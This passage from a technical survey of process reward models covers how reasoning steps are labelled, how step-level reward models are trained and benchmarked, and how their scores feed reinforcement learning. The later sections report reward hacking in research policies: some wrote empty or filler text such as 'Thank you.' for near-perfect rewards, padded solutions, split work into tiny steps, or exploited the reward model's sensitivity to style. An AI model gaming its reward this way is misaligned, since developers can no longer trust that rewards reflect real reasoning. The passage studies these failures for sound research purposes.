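A soft label avoids these all-or-nothing mistakes, but it is imprecise. A label of 0.375 from eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.17. The label also measures the chance of success, so a correct step can get a label well below 1 because the completer often makes mistakes later.

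Wang and colleagues sampled solutions to the training problems of GSM8K and MATH from two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. After removing duplicates, they had about 440,000 solutions, and they generated eight continuations for each step. If solutions averaged five steps, that would be about 17.6 million continuations. They acknowledge the heavy computation but say it costs far less than human labels. *SCAN* (2025), a later attempt to improve the method, names heavy computation and the high proportion of noisy labels as the method's two main problems. Searching for the first error instead of testing every step can save computation. If some continuations from the middle of a solution succeed, the search moves to the second half, and if none do, it moves to the first.

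To check the labels, the researchers judged 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with these judgments 86% of the time when N was 4. Agreement fell as N increased, which the researchers attribute to false positives. This fits the 30% example, in which the wrong division gets a good hard label 76% of the time with four continuations and 94% with eight. Soft labels came closer to the human judgments as N grew. Reward models trained on the two kinds of label still performed about equally well, and the main experiments used hard labels because they were more convenient.

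The 86% figure is probably too high for new problems. The completer had trained on the questions the 160 steps came from, and in a related test, removing those questions from its training data made the labels markedly worse. GSM8K is also easy, so a completer rarely fails after a correct step.

### Model judges and agreement filtering

A language model can also read a solution and directly judge whether each step is correct, as a human labeler would. These labels don't depend on anyone's ability to finish the solution, but the model must be able to spot the errors.

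Zhang and colleagues at Qwen compared sources of labels by training reward models of the same size on each. They created 860,000 solutions and labelled them once with sampled continuations and once with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge. They also trained on Math-Shepherd's published labels and on PRM800K. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones and is low if either is low. The table gives the scores on GSM8K, on the much harder Omni-MATH, and averaged over four problem sets.

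| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best average with the least data, but they come from PRM800K, which covers other solutions from another model. The comparison between continuations and the judge is more direct because both labelled the same solutions. Labels from continuations gave better results than the judge's on the easy problems and much worse results on the hard ones. On Omni-MATH, the reward model trained on labels from Qwen's continuations accepted only 54.4% of the sound solutions, compared with 95.4% for the one trained on the judge's labels. This fits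 the explanation above, in which a completer fails after a correct step and the step is labelled wrong.

Judges typically err by missing mistakes. When the researchers tested the 72-billion-parameter judge itself on Omni-MATH, it accepted 90.9% of the sound solutions but located the first error in only 36.6% of the flawed ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model trained to reason at length, scored 91.7% and 74.8%. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge, and the 46.5 in the table should not be taken as the method's limit.

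Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on this set did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and significantly better than one trained on all the continuation labels. The filter reduces the amount of training but not the amount of labelling, because both methods still have to label every solution first.

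The filter would probably help with Solution B. Labels based on the continuations would mark its division as correct, but a competent judge would mark it as wrong, so the filter would remove the solution from the data. This keeps the reward model from learning that the division is correct, but doesn't teach it that the division is wrong. ProcessBench includes 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a correct answer but a flawed step. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's data detected the error in 1.2% of them, one trained on PRM800K in 28.2%, and Qwen's released model of the same size, trained on filtered data, in 56.0%.

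The researchers also compared hard and soft labels again, this time with 3 million solutions. The choice made little difference before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The researchers explain this partly by arguing that correctness should be yes or no. They also tried requiring more successful continuations before calling a step good. A minimum of four out of eight would have rejected B's division, but results were best when one success was enough and got worse as the threshold rose. A stricter rule presumably rejects too many correct steps on hard problems.

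These rankings depend on the test. When the same four reward models were used to pick the best of eight solutions, judged by the final answer, they all scored between 64.3% and 65.9%, and Qwen's continuation labels did better than the human labels.

### Labels from running code

Unlike ordinary prose, a program can be checked by running it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, used this to label individual lines of code. They started with short Python problems that had correct reference programs, and labelled every line of those programs positive. To get negative examples, they had a language model rewrite one line at a time, sometimes changing what the line did and sometimes only how it was written. They then ran the program with the new line in place, and labelled the line positive if the program passed all the tests and negative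 if it failed any.

Suppose a program for the pen problem contains the line "packs = pens / 3". Changing the 3 to a 4 makes the program return £5 instead of £7, so the new line gets a negative label. Because the rest of the program was correct, the failure must come from the change. This locates the error much more precisely than a failed test on a program that a model wrote from scratch. The method can still give a negative label to a sensible line that would suit a different program. For example, a line that counts from 1 may fail only because the lines after it are written for a count that starts at 0.

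The procedure produced 3,469 positive and 2,674 negative training examples, far fewer than PRM800K. Weak tests were the main source of error. If the only test uses 12 pens, the line "packs = 4" passes, although it is wrong for any other number. Ye and colleagues found that faulty lines were passing this way, so they had a language model write more tests. A second test with 30 pens would expose the line, because the program would still return £7 instead of £19.

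An unfinished program may not run, so tests can't label it directly. Some researchers therefore apply Math-Shepherd's idea to code by having a model complete the program from a given point and testing the result. The labels have the same noise as in mathematics. *FunPRM* reduces this noise using test results from finished programs, which are more reliable. It gives every sampled label an adjustable correction, trains the reward model briefly on the corrected labels, measures how well the model then scores finished programs, and adjusts the corrections to reduce the error. This assumes that labels that help a reward model judge finished programs are also more accurate for unfinished ones, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

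A program can also pass every test without being good. In *Reasoning Through Execution*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sorting program that passes, but whose running time grows with the square of the list's length. Their system guides a model while it solves a problem, and treats each round of writing and running code as a step. The score includes test results, measurements such as running time, and the model's own critique.

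In mathematics and logic, the counterpart to running code is formal verification, in which software checks a statement written in a precise formal language. The 2026 edition of the survey of process reward models by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues describes FOVER, a method that uses two such tools, Z3 and Isabelle, to produce accurate step labels. It works only when someone can express the steps in a form the software accepts.

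Some attempts to label steps have failed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried splitting solutions at sentences, line breaks and explicit step markers, with labels from model judges, rules that matched intermediate values and measures of the model's uncertainty. No combination gave the policy a useful signal across three model sizes and two datasets. Even scoring methods that looked plausible were specific to the task, and those that suited linear algebra differed substantially from those that suited logical inference.

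## Training and testing a step-level reward model

Developers can use labelled steps to train a process reward model, which then scores the steps of unlabelled solutions. Many of these models are classifiers that output a probability after each step. Others write a critique of each step before scoring it, and some also run code to check the step.

### Classifiers

A classifier reads the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, then estimates the probability that the step is correct. Developers usually build the classifier from a language model. Some replace the layer that predicts tokens with a small one that outputs scores. Lightman and colleagues kept the token layer and trained the model to predict each step's label as a single token, so they could use ordinary language-model training code. Either way, the model scores every step of a finished solution in one pass.

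The usual loss is binary cross-entropy. If r is the score for a step and y is its label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, then:

loss = −[y × log(r) + (1 − y) × log(1 − r)]

Suppose a classifier scores the three steps of Solution C at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The labels are 1, 1 and 0, because only the voucher step is wrong, so the losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36. If the voucher step had scored 0.9, its loss would be 2.3, and training would lower that score sharply. The formula also works for soft labels. With a label of 0.375, the loss is lowest when the score is 0.375. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* lists two alternative losses, the squared difference between score and label and a pairwise loss that applies the Bradley–Terry formula to two candidate steps.

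An outcome reward model can have much the same architecture. Lightman and colleagues trained one for comparison that made a prediction at every token, but every token in a solution had the same target. All three lines of Solution C would be labeled wrong, so the model could learn only from other solutions that the first two are fine.

### Models that write a critique first

A classifier gives no reasons for its score, and it can't spend more computation on a difficult step. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, trained a model that checks each step in four stages:

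1. The model writes an analysis of the step.
2. It writes a short Python program to test the step.
3. Software runs the program and adds the output to the text.
4. The model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the step is correct, and the probability of "Yes" becomes the score.

Code can check whether a calculation is correct, but not whether it is the right calculation for the problem. For Solution B, a program that divides 12 by 3 would return 4 and expose the wrong division. The error in Solution C is harder to catch because a program that adds 8 and 1 would return 9, which matches the faulty step. The analysis therefore has to include the fact that a voucher lowers the price.

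The model can also critique the same step several times and average the scores. If three critiques give 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the average is 0.6, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. Averaging removes some of the randomness but doesn't help if every critique makes the same mistake.

Zhao and colleagues needed only 23,000 training examples. A larger reasoning model wrote the critiques and programs, and they discarded about half of the candidate examples because two automatic labelling methods disagreed on them. With repeated checks, their 7-billion-parameter model beat a conventional 72-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model on ProcessBench.

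In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used even less data. They had a reasoning model critique solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels, which took about 8,000 step labels. ThinkPRM, the model they trained on these critiques, scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than a classifier built from the same base model and trained on 712,000 labels. Although all its training data was mathematical, ThinkPRM also beat classifiers trained on all of PRM800K by 8% on a set of science questions and by 4.5% on programming problems.

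Only 1,000 critiques were probably enough because the base model could already reason about mathematics. But before training, it was an unreliable judge. Changing a few words in the instructions could move its score by 3 to 4 points. It sometimes solved the problem itself instead of checking the solution, or repeated itself until it ran out of space. Training mostly fixed these faults.

The filter checks a critique's verdicts but not its reasoning, so a critique can pass even if it reaches the right verdict for a bad reason, which is the same problem as in Solution B. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious critiques may remain.

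Critiques also take a lot of compute to generate. ThinkPRM typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per solution. At 3,000 tokens per critique, checking 500 solutions to one problem means generating 1.5 million tokens, whereas a classifier only has to read the solutions.

### Turning step scores into one score

To choose between solutions, developers need one score for each. The common rules are to multiply the step scores, take the lowest or take the last. These three made-up solutions show how much the choice can matter:

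| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.90 for each of six steps | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.96, 0.75, 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| F | 0.50, 0.60, 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

The product selects E, the minimum selects D and the last value selects F.

The right rule depends on what the scores measure. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, then the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues used the product for this reason. The product favors short solutions. In D, for example, six fairly high scores multiply to only 0.53. The minimum avoids this, but it gives a solution with one doubtful step the same score as one with ten equally doubtful steps. The choice hardly mattered in their experiments, where the reward model picked from 1,860 solutions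 per problem and the chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

If each score instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, the last score already takes the earlier steps into account, and multiplying the scores would count the same risk several times. F would then be a solution that started badly and recovered. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) chose their rules according to what the scores measure, using the last score for a reward model from the developer Skywork that estimates success and the minimum for a Qwen model that looks for the first error.

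### Picking the best of several solutions

A common way to test a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them and picks the highest-scoring one, and software checks its final answer. A better reward model should pick a correct answer more often.

Lightman and colleagues used this test in 2023 to compare process and outcome supervision. Their process reward model, trained on PRM800K, beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote at every N, and its lead grew as N increased. On 234 recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions per question, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

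This comparison was not quite fair because the training data differed. The outcome reward model learned from about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while PRM800K consists mostly of convincing wrong solutions. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which every reward model trained on the same solutions. Their large process reward model replaced the human labelers. They compared three kinds of label:

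- a label for each step up to the first error, from the large reward model
- one label per solution from the large reward model, which was "correct" only if the model accepted every step
- one label per solution from a check of the final answer

With 500 solutions to choose from, step labels gave clearly better results than either kind of outcome label for every amount of training data the researchers tried. Whole-solution labels from the large reward model worked better than answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions like B.

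They were unsure which of the two outcome baselines is fairer. An answer check is the more literal form of outcome supervision, but its main weakness, passing solutions like B, may matter more in MATH than in other tasks. They considered the large reward model's labels more relevant and encouraged readers to draw their own conclusions. The two baselines measure different things. Comparing step labels with the large model's whole-solution labels isolates the value of knowing where the error is. Comparing them with answer checks shows what a developer would gain over that cheaper method, including catching solutions like B.

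Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in final-answer error between process and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. Their results suggest that a little process supervision works about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that process supervision outperforms outcome supervision as the number of labels grows.

### Choosing between an agent's attempts

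Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for agents in *ToolComp*, using a benchmark of 485 questions that require a chain of tool calls, such as web searches, weather lookups and calculations in Python. They built both kinds of reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, with step labels from GPT-4o, and had each choose from 30 attempts at every question. On attempts by the original Llama model, the process reward model picked a correct answer 42.65% of the time, compared with 23.89% for the outcome reward model. On attempts by a fine-tuned version, the process reward model reached 60.25%, about 11 percentage points above the outcome reward model.

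That lead depends on an unusual way of combining the scores, which is to take the highest:

| Rule | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 60.25% |
| Average | 25.74% |
| Minimum | 23.68% |
| Product | 23.06% |

The process reward model would have done much worse than the outcome reward model if it had scored each attempt by the minimum, average or product of its step scores instead of the maximum. Nath and colleagues found that the minimum and the average penalize a wrong step even when the agent recovers from it. An agent can try a useless search, rephrase it and still find the answer, whereas an uncorrected error in a mathematical solution usually ruins the steps after it. The product favored short attempts. The maximum tended to come from late steps, which are a better sign of success.

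The researchers compared the rules on the benchmark itself, so 60.25% may be somewhat too high, but choosing the best of a few rules can't plausibly explain a 35-point gap. The maximum would still be a risky reward for training, because a single high-scoring step can give a bad attempt a high score.

The best reward model judged each step as a whole, including the tool's output. Without that output, accuracy fell from 60.25% to 55.43%. Judging the agent's thought, its choice of tool and its input to the tool separately lowered accuracy to 49.48%, even with the output included. Nath and colleagues suspect that labels for such small parts are noisy and too restrictive.

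### Finding the first wrong step

Best-of-N selection is a coarse test. If all N solutions are wrong, even a perfect reward model can't pick a correct one. Because only the final answer counts, a reward model also gets full credit for picking a solution that reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, such as Solution B. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that such solutions become more common as problems get harder. Among solutions with a correct final answer, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

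ProcessBench directly tests how well a model judges steps by having it find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from these four sets.

The correct labels come from annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, who had a reference solution to each problem. At least three of them had to agree on a label. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because even five annotators did not produce three matching answers. The benchmark therefore probably leaves out many of the hardest cases.

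A classifier needs a threshold for this test, typically 0.5, and its answer is the first step that scores below the threshold. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for Solution C, the classifier correctly selects the voucher step. If the second score were 0.45, it would select the second step and get no credit, even though it had detected that the solution was flawed.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

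F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed solutions × accuracy on sound solutions) / (accuracy on flawed solutions + accuracy on sound solutions)

A model that accepts every solution scores 0, because it is right about all the sound solutions but none of the flawed ones. The Qwen judge accepted 90.9% of sound Omni-MATH solutions but located the error in only 36.6% of flawed ones. Its score is 52.2, while the ordinary average of the two accuracies is 63.8.

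In 2024, the best process reward model that Zheng and colleagues tested averaged 56.5 across the four sets. General models told to find the first error did better. GPT-4o scored 61.9, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9. The researchers credit the general models' ability to reason before they judge, and GenPRM and ThinkPRM use the same idea. Reasoning models have improved greatly since 2024, so the best current ones probably score above 87.9.

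Classifiers have improved more slowly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) presents a training method that beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the 2025 Qwen model trained on filtered labels, by 4.2% on the MATH portion of ProcessBench. The Qwen model still had the best overall result in that comparison, which the paper attributes to the model's large amount of step-level training data.

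The two kinds of test can give conflicting results, as they did in Qwen's comparison of label sources. A developer who only needs a model to choose answers may therefore gain little from a higher ProcessBench score.

### Changes that keep or break the logic

A reward model should score a solution about the same after it is reworded and much lower after an edit breaks its logic. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by editing solutions from ProcessBench and scoring them with two open 7-billion-parameter reward models. The table gives the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

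| Edit | Qwen model | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an invented assumption into the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models' scores were stable when only the wording changed, but inconsistent when the logic broke. The Qwen model penalized many invented assumptions heavily and missed many others, while the Skywork model penalized them only weakly on average. A small drop in score is not always a fault, because an invented assumption that no later step uses may do little harm, and "12 ÷ 3 = 4" is correct with or without the question. The paper's evidence on solutions paired with an unrelated question is contradictory. Its text describes the Skywork model as reliably detecting the mismatch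 and the Qwen model as mostly missing it, but its averages show a larger drop for the Qwen model.

### Why selection is easier than training

All of these tests use solutions from a policy that was not optimized against the reward model. Lightman and colleagues did not train their policy on the reward model's scores, and Nath and colleagues left that for later work. In such tests, a flaw in the reward model affects the results only if one of the solutions happens to exploit it.

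If one in 10,000 of a policy's solutions contains a trick that earns a nearly perfect score, a best-of-500 test will include such a solution for only about 5% of problems. A training run that samples 100,000 solutions will include about ten, and each high reward makes the trick more likely in the next batch, so a trick too rare to affect selection much can become common during training. Selecting from many solutions can expose some flaws in a reward model even without training. On the easiest MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues' outcome reward model did slightly worse as it had more solutions to choose from, although their process reward model did not.

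Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With a small Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the policy never solved more than about 4% of the problems. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no wrong step, and a model trained to find the first error doesn't check whether a solution makes progress.

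The Skywork reward responded partly to style. On new problems, the trained policy's solutions averaged 0.64, compared with 0.25 before training. When the researchers reworded these solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain came from the wording. Rewording had hardly changed the scores of ordinary solutions in the earlier test, although that test used a larger Skywork model. The policy may have learned to trigger a sensitivity to style in the reward model that ordinary solutions rarely trigger.

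A reward model that resisted deliberate manipulation could still make other scoring mistakes. Text designed to inflate scores raised the small Skywork model's average on eight flawed solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92, but slightly lowered the Qwen model's average. Yet it was the Qwen model that gave a perfect reward to an empty sentence.

The policy in these experiments was small and the problems were very hard for it, so its low accuracy alone proves little. A larger policy or easier problems might have produced real progress. But both rewards rose close to their maximum while the policy was failing, and a reward that tracked correct reasoning should have stayed low.

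## Using step scores in reinforcement learning

When Tiwari and colleagues used a process reward model's scores as the only reward, their policies learned to raise the scores without solving the problems. A more accurate reward model would help, but the result also depends on how the algorithm turns step scores into policy updates.

### Adding up the scores

The policy gradient needs a number for how good each token was. Outcome-only GRPO uses one number for the whole response. With step scores the number can differ from step to step, and the standard rule in reinforcement learning gives each step credit for its own reward and every reward after it:

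credit for step t = r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + ...

Here r(t) is the score of step t, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Later rewards count because an early step affects what follows. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, such as the average for the group, and applies the result to every token in the step.

A solution doesn't improve just because it contains more good steps, so adding up step scores makes less sense than adding up rewards in a video game, where the aim is to collect points. Suppose a process reward model scores three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 because the last one is wrong. With no discounting (γ = 1), the sum is 2.0. If the policy first restates the question twice, and each restatement scores 0.95 because nothing in it is false, the sum rises to 3.9, even though the solution still ends in the same error. The restatements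 also get the most credit, 3.90 and 2.95, because each step is credited with its own score plus all later scores, and the restatements come first.

Negative scores instead encourage a policy to write fewer steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests scoring each step by the logarithm of the estimated probability that it is correct. This is never above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total. The three steps now add up to −1.82, and the restatements lower this to −1.92. But a policy can also avoid negative scores by stopping early. The empty sentence that earned a perfect score in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment would total 0, the highest possible.

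In *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this a "cumulative trap" because summing step scores leads to longer solutions or too little exploration, depending on the sign of the scores. Their method, PASS, divides by length to reward the average value instead. Averaging weakens the incentive to add restatements but may not remove it. In the example above, a plain average would still rise from 0.67 to 0.78 because the restatements score higher than the real steps. PASS also normalizes the step, outcome and format rewards separately before combining them, so that variation in one doesn't distort the others. Wang and colleagues report consistent gains over GRPO in mathematics and question answering.

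### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Developers who use a process reward model to pick the best of several solutions often judge each solution by its lowest step score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that training should use the same rule. Its method, PURE, gives the worst step a credit equal to its score, and gives every earlier step the same credit because those steps led to it. Later steps get zero because they can't change the minimum.

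In the example, the minimum is 0.2 with or without the restatements, so padding gains nothing. PURE approximates this rule by reweighting the scores, which lets developers keep code that adds them up:

new score = score × exp(−score / T) / (sum of exp(−score / T) over all steps)

A small T gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score. With the researchers' setting of T = 0.1, the scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.001, 0.001 and 0.200. Their sum is 0.201, and adding the two restatements raises it only to 0.202.

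Cheng and colleagues compare the sum and minimum rules on a nine-step solution from training, in which the first three steps plan the work and several later ones contain errors. Their reward model gives wrong steps negative scores. Before a baseline was subtracted, the sum rule gave the planning steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 and every later step a negative credit. A policy trained on such credits learns to plan but never solve the problem. The minimum rule gave every step a negative credit, with the lowest, −0.32, on the first wrong step.

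The researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both runs with the sum rule collapsed at update 25, even the one that also used some answer checks. By update 80, their average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from the model's 39.5% before this training. With the minimum rule, training on step scores alone reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from answer checks alone. It also matched the accuracy of answer checks on MATH-500 in about 30% as many updates.

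The best result, 53.3%, came from combining step scores with answer checks on a tenth of the problems. Most of its lead over answer checks alone comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The model trained with the combination solved 82.5% of them, and the model trained with answer checks alone solved 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the two models averaged 46.0% and 45.3%. The combination also beat answer checks alone on the two other Qwen models, by 3.8 and 2.7 percentage points.

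The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In the run that used only step scores, accuracy on the training problems fell sharply at update 270 while the process reward rose. The policy had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score for a greeting doesn't account for the missing solution. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that relied on step scores alone. Since they report each run's best saved checkpoint, the 49.3% doesn't reflect the drop in accuracy.

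Subtracting an average reward as a baseline at every step caused another failure, because solutions with more steps lost more. Suppose two solutions each earn a total of 0.3 and the baseline is 0.1 per step. A three-step solution ends up at 0 and a six-step one at −0.3. The policy learned to write everything as one very long step, which left the reward model with no separate steps to judge.

### Rewarding progress

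Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose a different kind of score. They argue that a process reward should measure how much a step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They estimate that chance by having a second policy, the "prover", finish the solution many times:

progress = prover's chance of success after the step − its chance before the step

If the prover is the policy from the pen example, the correct division raises the chance from 62% to 70% and gets +0.08, while the wrong one gets −0.32. "12 is an even number" gets 0, and any number of restatements would also get 0.

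If a step's reward were the chance of success after it, the reward would also depend on how good the situation was before the step. A step that lowers the chance from 80% to 75% would get a higher reward than one that raises it from 20% to 40%.

Setlur and colleagues add progress to the ordinary outcome reward, which makes the effective reward for a step:

policy's own chance of success after the step + α × prover's progress

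The prover has to differ from the policy. If they are the same, the progress term is the policy's chance of success after the step minus its chance before. The chance before doesn't depend on which step the policy chose, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't affect the average update. The remaining terms add up to the outcome term multiplied by 1 + α, so the update points in the same direction as it would with outcome rewards alone.

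A very strong prover doesn't help distinguish good steps from bad ones, because it can recover from a bad step and almost always succeeds. A very weak prover fails after either kind of step. One useful choice is a prover that makes K attempts with the current policy and keeps the best. Suppose the policy has a 5% chance of success after one step and 20% after another, a gap of 15 percentage points. With four attempts, the chances of at least one success are 19% and 59%, so the gap grows to about 40 points. With 100 attempts, both chances are above 99% and the gap almost disappears. Setlur and colleagues found, both in theory and in experiments, that even a prover weaker than the policy can help.

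Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict progress so that they wouldn't have to generate so many continuations during training. They report that earlier reward models with automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%, especially in reinforcement learning. Using progress rewards in reinforcement learning improved accuracy by more than 6% over an outcome reward model and required a sixth to a fifth as many samples. The experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Some trained policies also solved hard problems that the starting policy failed to solve even with a very large number of attempts.

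This approach conflicts with the view of Zhang and colleagues at Qwen that a process reward model should judge whether a step is correct. Setlur and colleagues reply that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to discover an answer. Their argument is convincing if the goal is more right answers, but progress is a poor measure of valid reasoning. If the prover usually fails to subtract the voucher, the wrong division would count as progress.

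### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Progress rewards resemble an older technique, potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The developer chooses a "potential", Φ, that estimates how promising a situation is, and adds this bonus to the reward at each step:

bonus = γ × Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

Ng and colleagues proved that such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof requires that the potential depend only on the problem and the text so far, and that γ be the same discount factor as in the original objective. For tasks that end, such as writing a response, the potential must also have the same value wherever the task ends, usually zero.

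The pen problem shows why this works. Let Φ be the policy's chance of success, set to zero at the end, with γ at 1:

| Solution | Division | Cost of packs | Voucher | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct division | 0.70 − 0.62 = +0.08 | 0.70 − 0.70 = 0 | 0 − 0.70 = −0.70 | −0.62 |
| Wrong division | 0.30 − 0.62 = −0.32 | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 | 0 − 0.30 = −0.30 | −0.62 |

The potentials in the middle cancel, so every solution to the problem gets the same total bonus. The bonuses give the policy an early signal that the correct division is better, but only the final answer determines which whole solution earns more. If Φ were instead a reward model's score and the developer didn't reset it at the end, the total bonus would include the score of the finished text, and the policy could gain by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

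The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, not how quickly training finds it. In the standard policy gradient, where each step gets credit for all later rewards, the bonuses from any step onward sum to the negative of the potential before that step. This sum acts as a baseline, so it doesn't change the average update. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, so the later terms don't cancel. As a result, their reward can redirect training and isn't directly covered by the 1999 guarantee.

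*SHAPE* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to segments of a model's reasoning, with a discount that depends on length and extra credit for pivotal tokens. The paper reports higher accuracy with considerably fewer tokens. A discount that varies with length prevents the exact cancellation shown in the table, so the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to this method either.

### DeepSeek's objections

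DeepSeek left process reward models out of the training of R1, the open reasoning model it released in January 2025. The company's report on R1 lists them among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels don't scale.
- A learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training process.

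DeepSeek accepted that such models are good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but concluded that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra computation.

The objection about reward hacking has held up well, and Cheng and colleagues also call hacking inevitable when training relies only on a process reward model. The objection about correctness applies mainly to hard problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a reward model's scores matched the correctness of answers reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on two harder sets, where many correct solutions got low scores.

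The extra computation seems less of an obstacle. In one later method, which scored steps with a small classifier, each training update took only about 1.1 times as long as in GRPO, not counting the training of the classifier. The later experiments show that step scores can help when the algorithm limits what the scores can influence. But most of them used policies with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion, so they don't show that DeepSeek made the wrong choice at its scale.

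### Using the scores only where answer checks fall short

VPPO, the remedy for solutions like C, adds little time. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the reward model only to find the first wrong step, because benchmarks such as ProcessBench measure that ability. In a sample of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average the first third was correct.

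VPPO gives every token in a correct solution a value of 1. In a failed solution, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. It then subtracts the group's average. For Solutions A, B and C to the pen problem, if all lines are equally long, this gives:

| Part of the solution | Answer check only | VPPO |
|---|---|---|
| All of A and B | +0.33 | +0.22 |
| C's two correct lines | −0.67 | −0.28 |
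| C's voucher error | −0.67 | −0.78 |

Neither column is divided by the standard deviation. VPPO discourages C's correct lines much less than its error, and for instruction-tuned models it raises the −0.28 to zero. But B still gets +0.22 on every line, including both errors, because VPPO doesn't check solutions with the right answer.

At first, the policy learned to exploit even this limited use of the scores. VPPO identifies steps by labels such as "Step 1", so the policy split its work into many small steps. Text that would have been part of a large wrong step then fell into smaller correct steps and earned a reward. Liu and colleagues mostly fixed this by withholding the reward from the end of the correct section. They excluded as many tokens as the question contains, because that length worked best.

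The table compares VPPO's average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks with that of GRPO and of a method that adds the average step score to the answer check.

| Starting model | GRPO | Average step score added | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B (instruction-tuned) | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

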